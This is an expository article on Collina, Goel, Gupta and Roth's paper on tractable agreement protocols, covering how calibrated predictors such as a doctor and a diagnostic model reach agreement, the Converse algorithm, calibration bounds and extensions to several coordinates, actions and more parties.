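# "Tractable Agreement Protocols" by Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth: results and techniques

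## What problem does the paper solve, and what was known before it?

An agreement protocol is a procedure in which parties take turns announcing a prediction or an action until their announcements are close enough. Economists and computer scientists have studied such procedures since the 1970s, mostly for idealised reasoners who start with the same beliefs and never miscalculate. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth (2024) ask how much of that idealisation the theory needs.

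Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth give the example of a doctor who works with a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode as input for a model, such as how a patient reacts to touch. So even if the model is more accurate on average, the doctor should overrule it for some patients. Sharing all the raw information is awkward when part of it is a clinical impression. Exchanging predictions is easier because, as Goel (2025) points out in *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols*, the two sides don't have to translate incompatible data or rely on explanations that can be complex or misleading.

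The main result is that if the doctor's and the model's predictions both meet a certain statistical condition, the two will nearly agree after a few exchanges for all but a small share of patients. Their final predictions will also be more accurate overall than either side's first ones. An efficient algorithm can make any existing model meet the condition, so neither side has to be a perfect reasoner.

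Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth wrote the paper at the University of Pennsylvania. They released it in November 2024 and published it at STOC 2025, the annual ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (pages 1532–1543). Their funders include the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI, through a Superalignment Fast Grant.

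### Three theorems about Bayesians

The earlier theory concerns Bayesians, who start from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible states of the world. When a Bayesian learns something, she discards the states it rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The result is her posterior. Two Bayesians have a common prior if they both know and start from the same distribution. They may still have different posteriors because they have seen different things.

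Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their estimates of the probability of an event are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal. Bob's estimate is common knowledge if Alice knows it, Bob knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, let P be the smallest event containing the true state that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. P divides into pieces, one for each thing Alice might have observed. Her estimate q₁ is common knowledge, so she would give the same number on every piece, and averaging over the pieces shows that the event they are estimating has probability q₁ within P. The same argument applied to Bob's possible observations shows that this probability is q₂. Both calculations use the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

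Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and an event that happens in a and d. Alice learns only whether the state is in {a, b} or in {c, d}, and Bob learns only whether it is d. Suppose the state is a. Alice's estimate is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. But Bob cannot rule out c, and in c Alice would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore cannot be sure that Alice knows his estimate, so their estimates are not common knowledge and can differ.

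Their disagreement soon ends if they talk. Alice announces 1/2, which reveals nothing because she would announce 1/2 in any state. Bob announces 1/3, and now both know that the state is not d. If the state were c, Alice would now know this and lower her estimate to 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Bob learns that the state is a or b and changes his estimate to 1/2 as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this always happens when each party can make only finitely many different observations: by announcing their posteriors back and forth, two people with a common prior end up at the same one. The reason is visible in the example. An informative announcement rules out states, and a finite list of states can shrink only finitely often. (The estimate they settle on need not be the one they would have reached by pooling all their information, a gap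 that later work took up.)

The number of steps, though finite, can be arbitrarily large. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which the two people repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) later showed that almost any finite exchange of numbers could be the opening of a conversation between perfect Bayesians. For instance, the two might both say 1/4 several times and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is an exchange in which one person declares certainty, 0 or 1, and the other replies with a different number.

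By 1982 it was known that the conversation would end, but there was no useful limit on its length. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gave one in 2005. He had conjectured that honest people fail to agree because the necessary conversation would be absurdly long, but he proved that it need not be. If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, then after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages. That is still a long conversation, but the limit is the same however many relevant facts each of them knows.

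His proof follows one quantity, the average of the squared estimate, where the average runs over all states weighted by the prior. Write A for the estimate Alice has just announced and B for Bob's estimate after hearing it. Bob now knows her number as well as his own facts. Averaged over all the situations in which Alice would have announced that number, his new estimate must therefore equal hers, and a line of algebra gives

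average of B² − average of A² = average of (B − A)².

As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side exceeds ε²δ, so each message raises the average square by more than that amount. The average square cannot exceed 1 because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the process must stop within 1/(ε²δ) messages.

A single real number can carry unlimited information in its decimals, so Aaronson gave a version in which each message is only "high", "medium" or "low", relative to the estimate of an imagined onlooker who hears every message and has no private information. This increases the number of messages by at most a constant factor. He also found cases in which announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages, although a better protocol would need only two in the same cases.

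### What the theorems ask of the parties

All three results need a common prior. Goel objects that it is hard to see where a doctor and a neural network would get one, given how different their training and experience are. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) shows that Aumann's proof also relies on unstated assumptions, including that the parties have common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that each updates on it by Bayes' rule. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities. He allowed that this might be evidence against common priors, though not conclusive evidence, since people may suspect each other of systematic errors. After showing that long conversations were not the obstacle to agreement, Aaronson concluded that the common prior was, and called the assumption "fundamentally misguided" as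 a way to understand disagreement.

Relying on Aaronson's bound also requires a correct prior, because his δ is a probability calculated under that prior. If the world follows some other distribution, it may keep producing exactly those states that Alice and Bob consider extremely unlikely, and the theorem then gives no guarantee of how often they will agree. It still establishes that both expect to agree when the conversation begins.

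The Bayesian approach also requires a great deal of computation. If a state of the world consists of n yes-or-no facts, the prior covers 2ⁿ states, a number with more than 3,000 digits when n = 10,000. A Bayesian has to compute averages over these states, and after every message she has to work out in which states the other party would have sent it and then compute the averages again.

Aaronson offered a way round this problem. He assumed that Alice and Bob can calculate the quantity of interest in any given state, and can draw random states from those either of them would consider possible before the conversation starts. He used these two subroutines to simulate the Bayesian conversation. Before speaking, Alice draws K states that fit her own facts. For each of them, she draws K states that Bob would then consider possible, then for each of those, K states that she would consider possible,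 and so on, with one level for every planned message. As messages arrive, she gives more weight to the branches that fit them. Both parties also add a little random noise to what they announce, because otherwise they would have to compute an estimate almost exactly when it lay extremely close to the border between two messages.

Even a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees all the facts and the whole transcript, could hardly distinguish the two simulated agents from real Bayesians. The amount of computation does not depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(ε⁶δ³). Even at ε = δ = 1/2, which is a very weak level of agreement, the procedure calls its subroutines more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ times. Aaronson expected later work to reduce this number, and pointed out that real people can probably sample more cleverly than he had assumed. He took the result as evidence that computation is not a fundamental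 barrier to agreement.

Collina and colleagues are more critical of the same result. They stress that the number of calls is super-exponential in 1/ε, and that each call requires a sample from a correct posterior, which may itself be computationally hard. Independence from n is a real achievement, but nobody can run the procedure, so their reading seems the better one for anyone who wants to build something. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which appeared some months before their paper, still listed as open the questions of when two parties can reach agreement in a computationally efficient way and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct.

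### Calibration as a weaker demand

In place of Bayesian updating, Collina and colleagues put calibration, which means that on the days when a forecaster says v, the outcome averages v. Take a weather forecaster over twenty days. On ten of them she says "30% chance of rain", and it rains on three. On the other ten she says "70%", and it rains on seven. She is calibrated. Had it rained on only five of the 70% days, she would not be, and anyone keeping a record could see that her 70% ought to have been 50%. In symbols, with pᵗ for the forecast on day t and yᵗ for the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), calibration requires for every value v that

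Σ (v − yᵗ) = 0, summed over the days t on which pᵗ = v.

A colleague who says "50%" on all twenty days is also calibrated, since it rained on ten of them. But he knows much less, and his average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the first forecaster. Calibration only requires each forecast to match how often it rained on the days it was given, so a forecaster can be calibrated without using the evidence well, or without having any.

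Calibration is therefore a weaker requirement than Bayesian updating. A Bayesian with a correct prior has to be right on average given everything she has observed, and the statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that this implies calibration. The colleague who always predicts 50% shows that the converse is false.

Calibration does not require a prior either. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an algorithm can keep its forecasts approximately calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary who sees the algorithm's past forecasts. The algorithm uses only its past forecasts and their outcomes, and chooses new forecasts so that its errors at each forecast value stay small in total. Collina and colleagues require a slightly stronger condition, which they call conversation calibration. Under this condition, the forecasts must also be calibrated given roughly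 what the other party has just said.

### Days and rounds

Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so it has no meaning for a single conversation. The paper therefore replaces the single conversation with a long series of them. Each day has one case to predict and its own conversation, and each round is one message in that conversation.

Each day a new case arrives, such as a patient, with an outcome between 0 and 1 that nobody knows yet. The model has some features of the case and the human has others. They take turns predicting the outcome, the model in odd rounds and the human in even ones. Each may use their own features, everything said so far that day, and the full record of earlier days. The conversation ends at ε-agreement, when two consecutive predictions are less than ε apart. With ε = 0.1, the predictions might be 0.30, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.50, and the conversation would end at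 round 4. Both sides then learn the outcome.

This set-up assumes no distribution over patients. An adversary may choose the whole sequence, so tomorrow's patients need not resemble today's. This changes the meaning of δ. In Aaronson's result, δ is the probability, under the prior, that Alice and Bob still disagree after 1/(ε²δ) messages. For Collina and colleagues, δ is the share of days on which the conversation may run longer than the bound. Over a long enough series of days, their bound is of the same order, 1/(ε²δ).

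The drawback is that the theorem's guarantee applies only to the series of patients, not to any particular patient. The theorem also requires the outcome at the end of every day, because the record of outcomes keeps the forecasts calibrated. A clinic can supply that for a test result due back the same afternoon, but less easily for five-year survival.

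## Why do calibrated parties who exchange numbers agree quickly?

Suppose the model predicts 0.6 on each of 100 days. The human answers 0.8 on 50 of those days and 0.4 on the other 50, and is right on average in each group, since the outcome is 1 on 40 of the "0.8" days and 20 of the "0.4" days. Predicting 0.6 every day would give a mean squared error of 0.24. The human's error is 0.16 on the "0.8" days and 0.24 on the "0.4" days, or 0.20 overall. The error falls by 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the model's prediction and the human's answer.

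The same thing happens with any numbers. Take n days on which one party says u, the other answers v, and the outcome y averages v. On each day

(u − y)² = (v − y)² + (u − v)² + 2(u − v)(v − y).

Over the n days the last term sums to zero, because the outcomes average v. That leaves

Σ(u − y)² − Σ(v − y)² = n(u − v)².

This is the identity behind Aaronson's bound, with recorded days in place of a prior. It requires only that the party who answers be right on average, however bad the first prediction was. A large disagreement then always brings a large gain in accuracy, and because squared error cannot fall below zero, the number of large disagreements is limited.

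### Conversation calibration

Ordinary calibration is too weak for this argument. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 on 50 days and 0.1 on 50 others, and the outcome is 1 on 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. The human then predicts 0.5 every day. The human is calibrated, since the outcome is 1 on 50 of the 100 days, but the mean squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. On the days when the model predicted 0.9, the human's 0.5 was far too low.

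Conversation calibration rules this out. In its exact form it requires, for each round k in which a party speaks and for all values v and v′, that

Σ (v − yᵗ) = 0, where the sum is over the days t that reach round k and on which the other party said v′ in round k − 1 and this party then said v.

No real forecaster can meet this condition exactly, so Collina and colleagues relax it in two ways. Because exact values might never repeat, they sort the other party's last prediction into buckets of width g(T), where T is the number of days. They also allow some error, so a party is (f, g)-conversation-calibrated if, for each of its rounds and each bucket, its predictions on the n days in that bucket have a distance to calibration of at most f(n).

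Conversation calibration is tractable because, unlike Bayesian updating, it conditions only on the last thing said. With ten buckets, there are ten cases to track in round 21. Conditioning on the whole conversation would mean 10²⁰ possible histories, nearly all of which would never occur, so nobody could check the forecasts against outcomes.

### Distance to calibration

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, we group the days by forecast, add up forecast minus outcome within each group, and sum the absolute values of these totals. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) illustrates that a tiny change in the forecasts can make this measure jump. If half the outcomes are 1, half are 0, and the forecaster always says 0.5, the error is zero. If every forecast is then shifted by a different tiny amount, each day becomes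 its own group and contributes about 1/2, so over 100 days the error jumps from 0 to about 50.

Distance to calibration, which comes from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), avoids this. It is the total amount by which one would have to change the forecasts to make them perfectly calibrated:

the minimum of Σ |pᵗ − qᵗ| over all perfectly calibrated sequences q.

In the example, the distance to calibration is the sum of the tiny shifts. This distance never exceeds expected calibration error, since replacing each forecast with the average outcome on the days with that forecast always gives a calibrated sequence. A bound on the distance is also enough for the agreement proof, because small changes in forecasts change squared error only slightly. If the forecasts are within a total distance γ of calibrated ones, their total squared error is at most 3γ higher than that of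 the calibrated forecasts.

### From falling error to fast agreement

Write E(k) for the mean squared error, over all T days, of the predictions that stand after round k. A conversation that has already ended keeps its final prediction. The days that go on past round k are exactly those on which the new prediction was at least ε away from the previous one. If the speaker is perfectly conversation-calibrated, each of these days contributes at least ε² to the fall in error. The days that end in round k cannot raise the error on balance, by the same identity. So

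E(k − 1) − E(k) ≥ ε² × (the share of days that go on past round k).

As long as more than a fraction δ of the days remains unresolved, each round cuts the mean squared error by more than ε²δ. The initial error is at most 1, so there can be only about 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. Both parties must be calibrated, because if only the model were, the human's even rounds could undo the error reductions from the model's odd rounds.

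Theorem 3.1 of the paper is this argument with the imperfections included. On a share 1 − δ of the days, the parties reach ε-agreement within

K ≤ 1/(ε²δ − β(T)) rounds,

where, with subscripts m for the model and h for the human,

β(T) = 3 [ g_m(T) + g_h(T) + f_m(g_m(T)·T)/(g_m(T)·T) + f_h(g_h(T)·T)/(g_h(T)·T) ].

The two g terms come from bucketing, since a party that knows only the bucket knows the other's prediction only to within the bucket's width. In the f terms, g(T)·T is the average number of days per bucket, so each fraction is the miscalibration per day in an average bucket. Narrower buckets make the g terms smaller but the f terms larger, because each bucket has fewer days to learn from. If f(n) grows like √n, the best width is about T^(−1/3), and β(T) shrinks at the same rate. Once β(T) is at most half of ε²δ, the bound becomes 2/(ε²δ) rounds (Corollary 3.2).

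According to Theorem 3.1, for any round k that at least a share δ of the days reach, the human's mean squared error after round k is also lower than that of either party's first predictions by at least k(ε²δ − β(T)). (The informal version in the paper's introduction has the gain growing as k/(ε²δ), which must be a misprint, because the gain would exceed 1.) The factor k is slightly too large, since at k = 2 the formula implies that the human's first predictions have a lower error than themselves. Adding up the drops in error gives a factor of k − 2 relative to the model's first predictions and k − 3 relative to the human's, but the difference from k hardly matters in a long conversation.

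### Converse: making a model conversation-calibrated

The theorem is useful only if someone can build a party that meets its condition. Collina and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Converse, which wraps around any existing model. Each day, Converse works as follows.

1. In round 1, the original model makes its prediction from the features of the case, and Converse passes this on unchanged.
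2. The human answers. If the answer is within ε of the model's prediction, the conversation ends.
3. Otherwise, Converse finds the bucket that contains the human's answer. It keeps a separate calibration routine for each combination of round and bucket, and it announces whatever the routine for this combination forecasts next.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the two agree.
5. When the outcome arrives, Converse passes it to every routine it used that day.

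The calibration routine can be any method that keeps forecasts close to calibrated on an arbitrary sequence of outcomes. By Theorem 3.8, if the routine's distance to calibration is at most f(n) after n days, Converse is conversation-calibrated with the same f, whatever the human says and whatever the outcomes are. This holds because each day falls into exactly one bucket in a given round, so each routine handles exactly the days on which the definition requires calibration.

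### Almost-One-Step-Ahead

Collina and colleagues use a routine called Almost-One-Step-Ahead, from *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024). Shortly before, Qiao and Zheng (2024) had shown in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that a distance to calibration of order √T was possible, but their forecaster required solving a game of size doubly exponential in T. Almost-One-Step-Ahead achieves the same rate with a few lines of simple calculation.

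It is easiest to start with a forecaster who cheats by seeing each day's outcome before choosing a forecast. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and keeps a running total of forecast minus outcome for each value. Before each day, the forecaster picks two neighbouring values where the lower one's total is at most zero and the upper one's is at least zero. Such a pair always exists, because the total at 0 can never be positive and the total at 1 can never be negative. The forecaster then chooses the upper value if the outcome is 1 and the lower value if it is 0.

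Suppose the values are tenths, and the totals are −0.4 at 0.6 and +0.2 at 0.7. If the outcome is 1, the cheat uses 0.7, and that total moves from +0.2 to −0.1. If the outcome is 0, it uses 0.6, and that total moves from −0.4 to +0.2. Each step moves a total towards zero or past it, so no total gets further than 1 from zero. There are m + 1 totals, so the cheat's expected calibration error is at most m + 1.

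An honest forecaster can't see the outcome first, but can keep the cheat's books and announce either of the two neighbouring values. This is what Almost-One-Step-Ahead does. Its forecast differs from the cheat's by at most 1/m per day, or T/m in total, which gives

distance to calibration ≤ T/m + m + 1,

and with m = √T this is 2√T + 1. Over 10,000 days that is 201, or about 0.02 per day.

Two details need adjusting before Converse can use the routine. The number of days a routine will run inside Converse isn't known in advance, so Collina and colleagues restart it each time the number of days doubles, which keeps the distance of order √T. The bound also has to be extended, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove it only for outcomes of 0 or 1, while the agreement theorem allows any outcome from 0 to 1. An outcome between two neighbouring values can move a total in the wrong direction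 by at most 1/m, so the extended bound is at most 3√T + 1.

For a while it was unclear whether any routine could do much better than √T. Qiao and Zheng found that even fair coin flips, the natural candidate for a hard case, don't rule this out. A forecaster who knows the outcomes are fair coin flips can keep the expected distance to order (log T)^(3/2) by shading the forecasts slightly to cancel past errors. The best lower bound they could prove was of order T^(1/3). In November 2026, Ji and Gu raised it to order √T with an adversary that counters such shading. When outcomes have so far exceeded forecasts, the adversary makes another 1 more likely, so a forecaster who wants to cancel the excess has to forecast too high on days when the forecast was already high, which is another kind of miscalibration. If the excess reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome from then on, and the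 forecaster can never reduce the excess. Every forecaster therefore has an expected distance of at least about 0.03√T against this adversary, so Almost-One-Step-Ahead can be improved only by a constant factor.

### What the model forgets after round one

Converse uses the features of the case only in round 1. From round 3 on, the model's announcement depends on the round, the bucket of the human's last answer, and the outcomes of earlier days in the same bucket. Two patients with different scans therefore get the same reply in the same round if the doctor's last number falls into the same bucket and the record of outcomes for that bucket has not changed in between. The model's information about a patient can affect later rounds only through its first number and the human's answers that follow.

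A conversation-calibrated human preserves the accuracy of the model's forecasts, but a human who answers 0.5 every day, whether the model forecasts 0.9 or 0.1, does not. In round 3, Converse uses its routine for answers near 0.5, and the outcomes on those days average 0.5. If those outcomes come in no particular order, the routine will soon forecast about 0.5 as well. The human and the model then agree almost at once, but with an error of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the model alone.

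This example is also a problem for Corollary 3.10, which says that if both parties run Converse, the final predictions beat both of their original models. The human's side first predicts in round 2, when its prediction must already be calibrated against the model's. If it opens with its original model unchanged, as the model's side does, that prediction may not be conversation-calibrated, and an original model that always predicts 0.5 reproduces the failure above. If it instead uses a calibration routine from round 2 onwards, the condition holds, but the human's own observations never enter the conversation. The parties still agree quickly in both cases. The accuracy claim requires a human who is calibrated and also uses what they see, which Theorem 3.1 allows but Converse does not provide. Conversation swap regret, a later condition from *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues,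 2025), brings each party's features into the later rounds as well.

### How many rounds and how many days?

Take ε = δ = 0.1, so that the parties should come within 0.1 of each other on 90% of days. Corollary 3.2 then allows up to 2,000 rounds per conversation. The required number of days comes from Theorem 3.5. If f(n) = n^α, and both parties choose the best bucket width, it is enough to have

T ≥ (24/(ε²δ))^((2−α)/(1−α)).

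For α = 1/2 the exponent is 3, which gives 24,000³, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ days. With the real constants, which replace √n with 2√n + 1, and the same rule for the bucket width, the figure rises to about 4.7 × 10¹³ days.

The number is so large because a round is only guaranteed to reduce the error by 0.001, and the imperfections must add up to less than half of that. Keeping them that small takes about 24,000 buckets, each with hundreds of millions of days in the early rounds.

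With expected calibration error in place of distance to calibration, the formula would ask for far more. The classical algorithms for that measure have an error of order T^(2/3). The best explicit exponent so far is 0.6629, from Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, whose proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists without giving an efficient way to run it. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, does give an efficient forecaster that beats 2/3, by an unspecified amount and with a computing time of about T^3.5. No forecaster can get below an exponent of 0.54389. Putting these exponents into the formula, with all constants in the rates set to 1, gives:

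| Measure of miscalibration | Exponent α | Days for ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to calibration | 0.5 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Expected calibration error, if a forecaster reached the lower bound | 0.54389 | 9.6 × 10¹³ |
| Expected calibration error, best explicit exponent | 0.6629 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Expected calibration error, classical algorithms | 0.6667 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |

"Tractable" in the paper's title means that rounds, days and computing time grow polynomially, that is, no faster than fixed powers of 1/ε and 1/δ. The number of days grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), so halving ε multiplies it by 64. Aaronson's simulation of Bayesians takes a number of steps that is exponential in the same expression. Each message also takes little computation, since Converse only has to look up one routine and find a suitable pair of neighbouring values. The number of days can still be far too large for any hospital,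 since 1/(ε⁶δ³) is a billion at ε = δ = 0.1.

These figures are worst-case upper bounds. They allow for an adversary who picks every patient, and for conversations in which the parties stay just over ε apart round after round. Actual conversations may end much sooner, and the paper does not show that anyone needs 10¹³ cases. The number of rounds is harder to improve in general, because Aaronson gives examples in which Bayesians who announce their estimates need almost 1/ε² messages. His examples apply here too, since Bayesians with a correct prior are conversation-calibrated in the long run.

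## What changes with many outcomes, actions, more parties or a single conversation?

The theorem so far covers two parties who predict a single number over a long series of days. A doctor may need predictions for ten test results, a choice of treatment, or the views of two colleagues as well as the model's. Collina and colleagues extend the theorem to these cases, and to two Bayesians who have only one conversation.

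### Predictions with several coordinates

Suppose each prediction is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of d blood tests. The parties reach ε-agreement when their lists differ by less than ε in every coordinate.

Full calibration would mean that on the days when a party announces a particular list, the average outcome equals that list. With ten possible values per coordinate, there are 10^d lists. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues point out in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) that the data and computation needed for full calibration therefore grow exponentially with d. Collina and colleagues instead require conversation calibration in each coordinate separately. The human's prediction for the third test must be calibrated given the bucket of the model's last prediction for that test, whatever the two have said about the other tests. With ten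 buckets and ten tests, there are 100 cases to track in each round. Converse needs little change because it can keep a separate routine for each combination of round, coordinate and bucket.

Theorem 4.2 says that on a share 1 − δ of the days, the parties reach ε-agreement within

K ≤ d/(ε²δ − β(T)) rounds,

where β(T) is d times its earlier value. Over a long enough series, the bound is of order d/(ε²δ). The factor d appears because the squared error, summed over the coordinates, can start as high as d.

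The bound has only one factor of d because the proof adds up the fall in error across all coordinates. Every unresolved day has a gap of at least ε in some coordinate, so it adds at least ε² to the total fall. Counting the gain in only one coordinate per round would introduce a second factor of d. Suppose d = 10 and the lists differ by ε in just one coordinate on each unresolved day, with the ten coordinates taking equal turns. Each coordinate is then in dispute on only a tenth of the unresolved days, so counting one per round would give a bound of d²/(ε²δ).

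Even the first factor of d is unnecessary when the list gives the probabilities of d diagnoses, exactly one of which is correct. The total squared error of the first prediction is then at most 2 for any d, so the same argument gives 2/(ε²δ). However, Converse runs its routines separately, so their d probabilities may not add up to 1. The algorithm of Noarov and colleagues can avoid this problem because it can keep its predictions inside any convex set, including the set of lists that add up to 1.

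The larger β(T) also increases the number of days needed. Repeating the one-dimensional calculation with f(n) = √n gives (24d/(ε²δ))³ days, so ten coordinates need 1,000 times as many days as one.

### Announcing actions instead of numbers

A doctor choosing between operating and waiting may not want to discuss a list of probabilities. In the action feedback setting, each party still forms a numerical prediction but announces only the best action according to that prediction. Both know the set A of possible actions and a utility U(a, y) between 0 and 1, which measures how good action a is when the outcome is y. They reach ε-agreement when, according to each party's own prediction, the other's action has utility within ε of the best action's. They may still name different actions if the choice hardly matters, or name the same action based on very different predictions.

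The theorem assumes that utility is linear in y, so that the utility of an average outcome equals the average of the utilities. If y lists the probabilities of d diagnoses, this is true for anyone who maximises expected utility, whatever each action is worth under each diagnosis. Linearity can fail if y is a single quantity, such as the level of a drug in the blood. A level that is too low one day and too high the next may average out to the right level, although the patient was badly off on both days. Treating "too low", "right" and "too high" as three separate outcomes restores linearity. The theorem also assumes a limit, L, on how fast utility can change as y changes.

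The condition on the parties is decision conversation calibration. Write ŷᵗ for a party's private prediction on day t in round k. In its exact form, the condition requires, for each round k in which the party speaks, each coordinate i and each pair of actions a and a′, that

Σ (ŷᵗ[i] − yᵗ[i]) = 0, where the sum is over the days t that reach round k and on which the other party named a in round k − 1 and this party then named a′.

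The relaxed form allows a total error of f(n) in a group of n days. With two actions there are only four groups per round, so this seems a more realistic demand on a doctor than calibration at every forecast value.

Suppose operating has a utility of 0.6 whether a tumour is benign or malignant, while waiting has a utility of 1 if it is benign and 0 if it is malignant. Operating is then better whenever the chance of malignancy is above 40%. On 100 days the model's message is "wait" and the doctor's reply is "operate". Her forecasts on those days range from 50% to 90% and average 70%, and 70 of the tumours turn out to be malignant. Operating yields a total utility of 60, and waiting would have yielded 30. The gain of 0.3 per day equals the average gain implied by her forecasts, even though her individual forecasts need not have been calibrated. This works because utility is linear in the outcome,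 so the average forecast determines the total utility of each action.

Squared error can't play the same role here, because it can rise while utility stays the same. Suppose the model privately forecasts 90% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and the outcome occurs at those rates. Its message is "operate" every day. The doctor, who sees the same message each day, always forecasts 70%, which is also unbiased. Mean squared error rises from 0.17 for the model to 0.21 for the doctor, but utility doesn't change because the action is the same.

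Total utility therefore replaces squared error in the proof. If the days that continue past a round gain at least ε on average, and more than a share δ of days continue, average utility across all days rises by more than εδ per round. Average utility cannot exceed 1, so on all but a share δ of days the conversation ends within about 1/(εδ) rounds. The exponent of ε is 1 instead of 2 because ε now measures a difference in utility, and the parties gain that whole difference. The number of coordinates doesn't affect the bound because utility is a single number.

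Lemma 5.4, which gives the gain per round, has a gap. Its proof assumes that whenever a conversation continues, the two actions differ in value by at least ε under the forecast of the party who has just spoken. But under the paper's definition of agreement, the conversation also continues if only the other party objects. Suppose ε is 0.1, the model forecasts 20% and recommends waiting, and the doctor then forecasts 45% and recommends operating. Operating is better by only 0.05 under her forecast, so she would accept waiting. It is worse by 0.2 under the model's forecast, so the conversation continues even though the average gain on such days is only 0.05.

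A different stopping rule repairs the proof. The conversation can end as soon as the party speaking finds the other's last action within ε of the best. Both can then accept that action, since the other party named it as the best. Whenever the conversation continues, the party speaking has found a gap of more than ε, as the lemma requires.

The constants in Theorem 5.2 also conflict with the lemma. In the theorem, utility rises by 2εδ per round, but the proof gets this figure by counting the gain from two rounds once for every round. With perfect calibration and the amended stopping rule, the protocol runs for at most 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds, or 101 at ε = δ = 0.1.

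To build a party that meets the condition, Collina and colleagues use the algorithm of Noarov and colleagues. This is hard because a prediction partly determines which group its own day belongs to. In the tumour example, raising a forecast from 39% to 41% changes the best action and so moves the day to another group. The algorithm keeps its predictions nearly unbiased in every group on any given list, even if the groups depend on the prediction itself and an adversary picks the outcomes. The average bias in a group of n days shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The computation per day is polynomial in d and in the number of groups, which is |A|² in each round. Noarov and colleagues also show that a decision maker who follows such predictions will have almost no swap regret, which means that no fixed rule of the form "whenever I chose a, I should have chosen b" would have done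 noticeably better.

The version of Converse for actions runs one copy of this algorithm per round. Like the original, it uses the features of the case only in round 1. By Theorem 5.9, the parties need a number of days of order

L²d³|A|⁵/(ε²δ²),

multiplied by a factor that depends on how small a chance of failure the randomised algorithm may have. The number of outcomes therefore affects the days but not the rounds. With ten outcomes, five actions, L = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, the expression is about 3 × 10¹⁰. This is probably pessimistic. The proof needs only d²|A|⁴ with some logarithms, which the theorem rounds up, and it applies the same error bound to every group, however few days the group contains. The original bound of Noarov and colleagues is smaller for small groups, and using it would reduce |A|⁴ to |A|², again apart from logarithms.

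An action reveals less than a number, so the parties can agree without sharing all their useful information. *Collaborative Prediction* adds conditions under which exchanging actions is still enough to compete with policies that use both parties' features.

### More than two parties

When n parties speak in turn, "Tractable Agreement Protocols" makes one of them the hub, normally the model. The hub must be calibrated given each other party's last prediction taken separately. With six parties and ten buckets, that makes 50 cases, whereas calibrating a party given the latest predictions of all the others together would involve 10⁵ combinations. The other parties need to be calibrated only given the hub's last prediction, so a doctor in a group of six has no more to keep track of than one who talks to the model alone. The conversation ends when everyone is within ε/2 of the hub, because any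 two parties are then within ε of each other.

The original Converse cannot act as the hub because it gives each case its own routine. With several other parties, every day belongs to several cases at once, and their routines might produce different predictions. The hub therefore uses the algorithm of Noarov and colleagues, which can find one prediction for overlapping cases.

If a conversation continues after a full cycle of n messages, at least one party was ε/2 or more away from the hub. Some party must have been that far away on at least 1/n of the unresolved days. Its predictions were more accurate than the hub's, by the same identity as before. The hub's next predictions are calibrated given that party's, so they are at least as accurate. While more than a share δ of days remain unresolved, the hub's mean squared error therefore falls in each cycle by at least

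(ε/2)² × δ/n = ε²δ/(4n).

This is Lemma E.4 without its error terms. It allows at most 4n/(ε²δ) cycles, or 4n²/(ε²δ) messages.

The paper's own bounds are smaller. The bound in Theorem E.3 tends to 4n/(ε²δ) rounds, where a round is one message, but its proof adds the gain from Lemma E.4 once per message instead of once per cycle. Theorem E.7 states a bound of 2n/(ε²δ), which is lower than Theorem E.3 can give for any number of days. The proof supports a bound on cycles that is linear in n, but the corresponding bound on messages grows as n².

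Aaronson's bound for N Bayesians may be no better when everyone has to agree at once. If the parties send messages along a network in which any party can reach any other in at most D steps, order ND²/(ε²δ) messages are enough for every pair to agree. With a hub, D is 2, so the bound is linear in N. But if δ is the chance of failure for each pair, getting everyone to agree at once means dividing δ among the N − 1 pairs that include the hub, which brings the bound back to order N²/(ε²δ).

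The number of days rises steeply, to order n⁶/(ε¹²δ⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. The hub has to sort both its own predictions and everyone else's into buckets, and the algorithm for overlapping groups needs many days in each combination of buckets.

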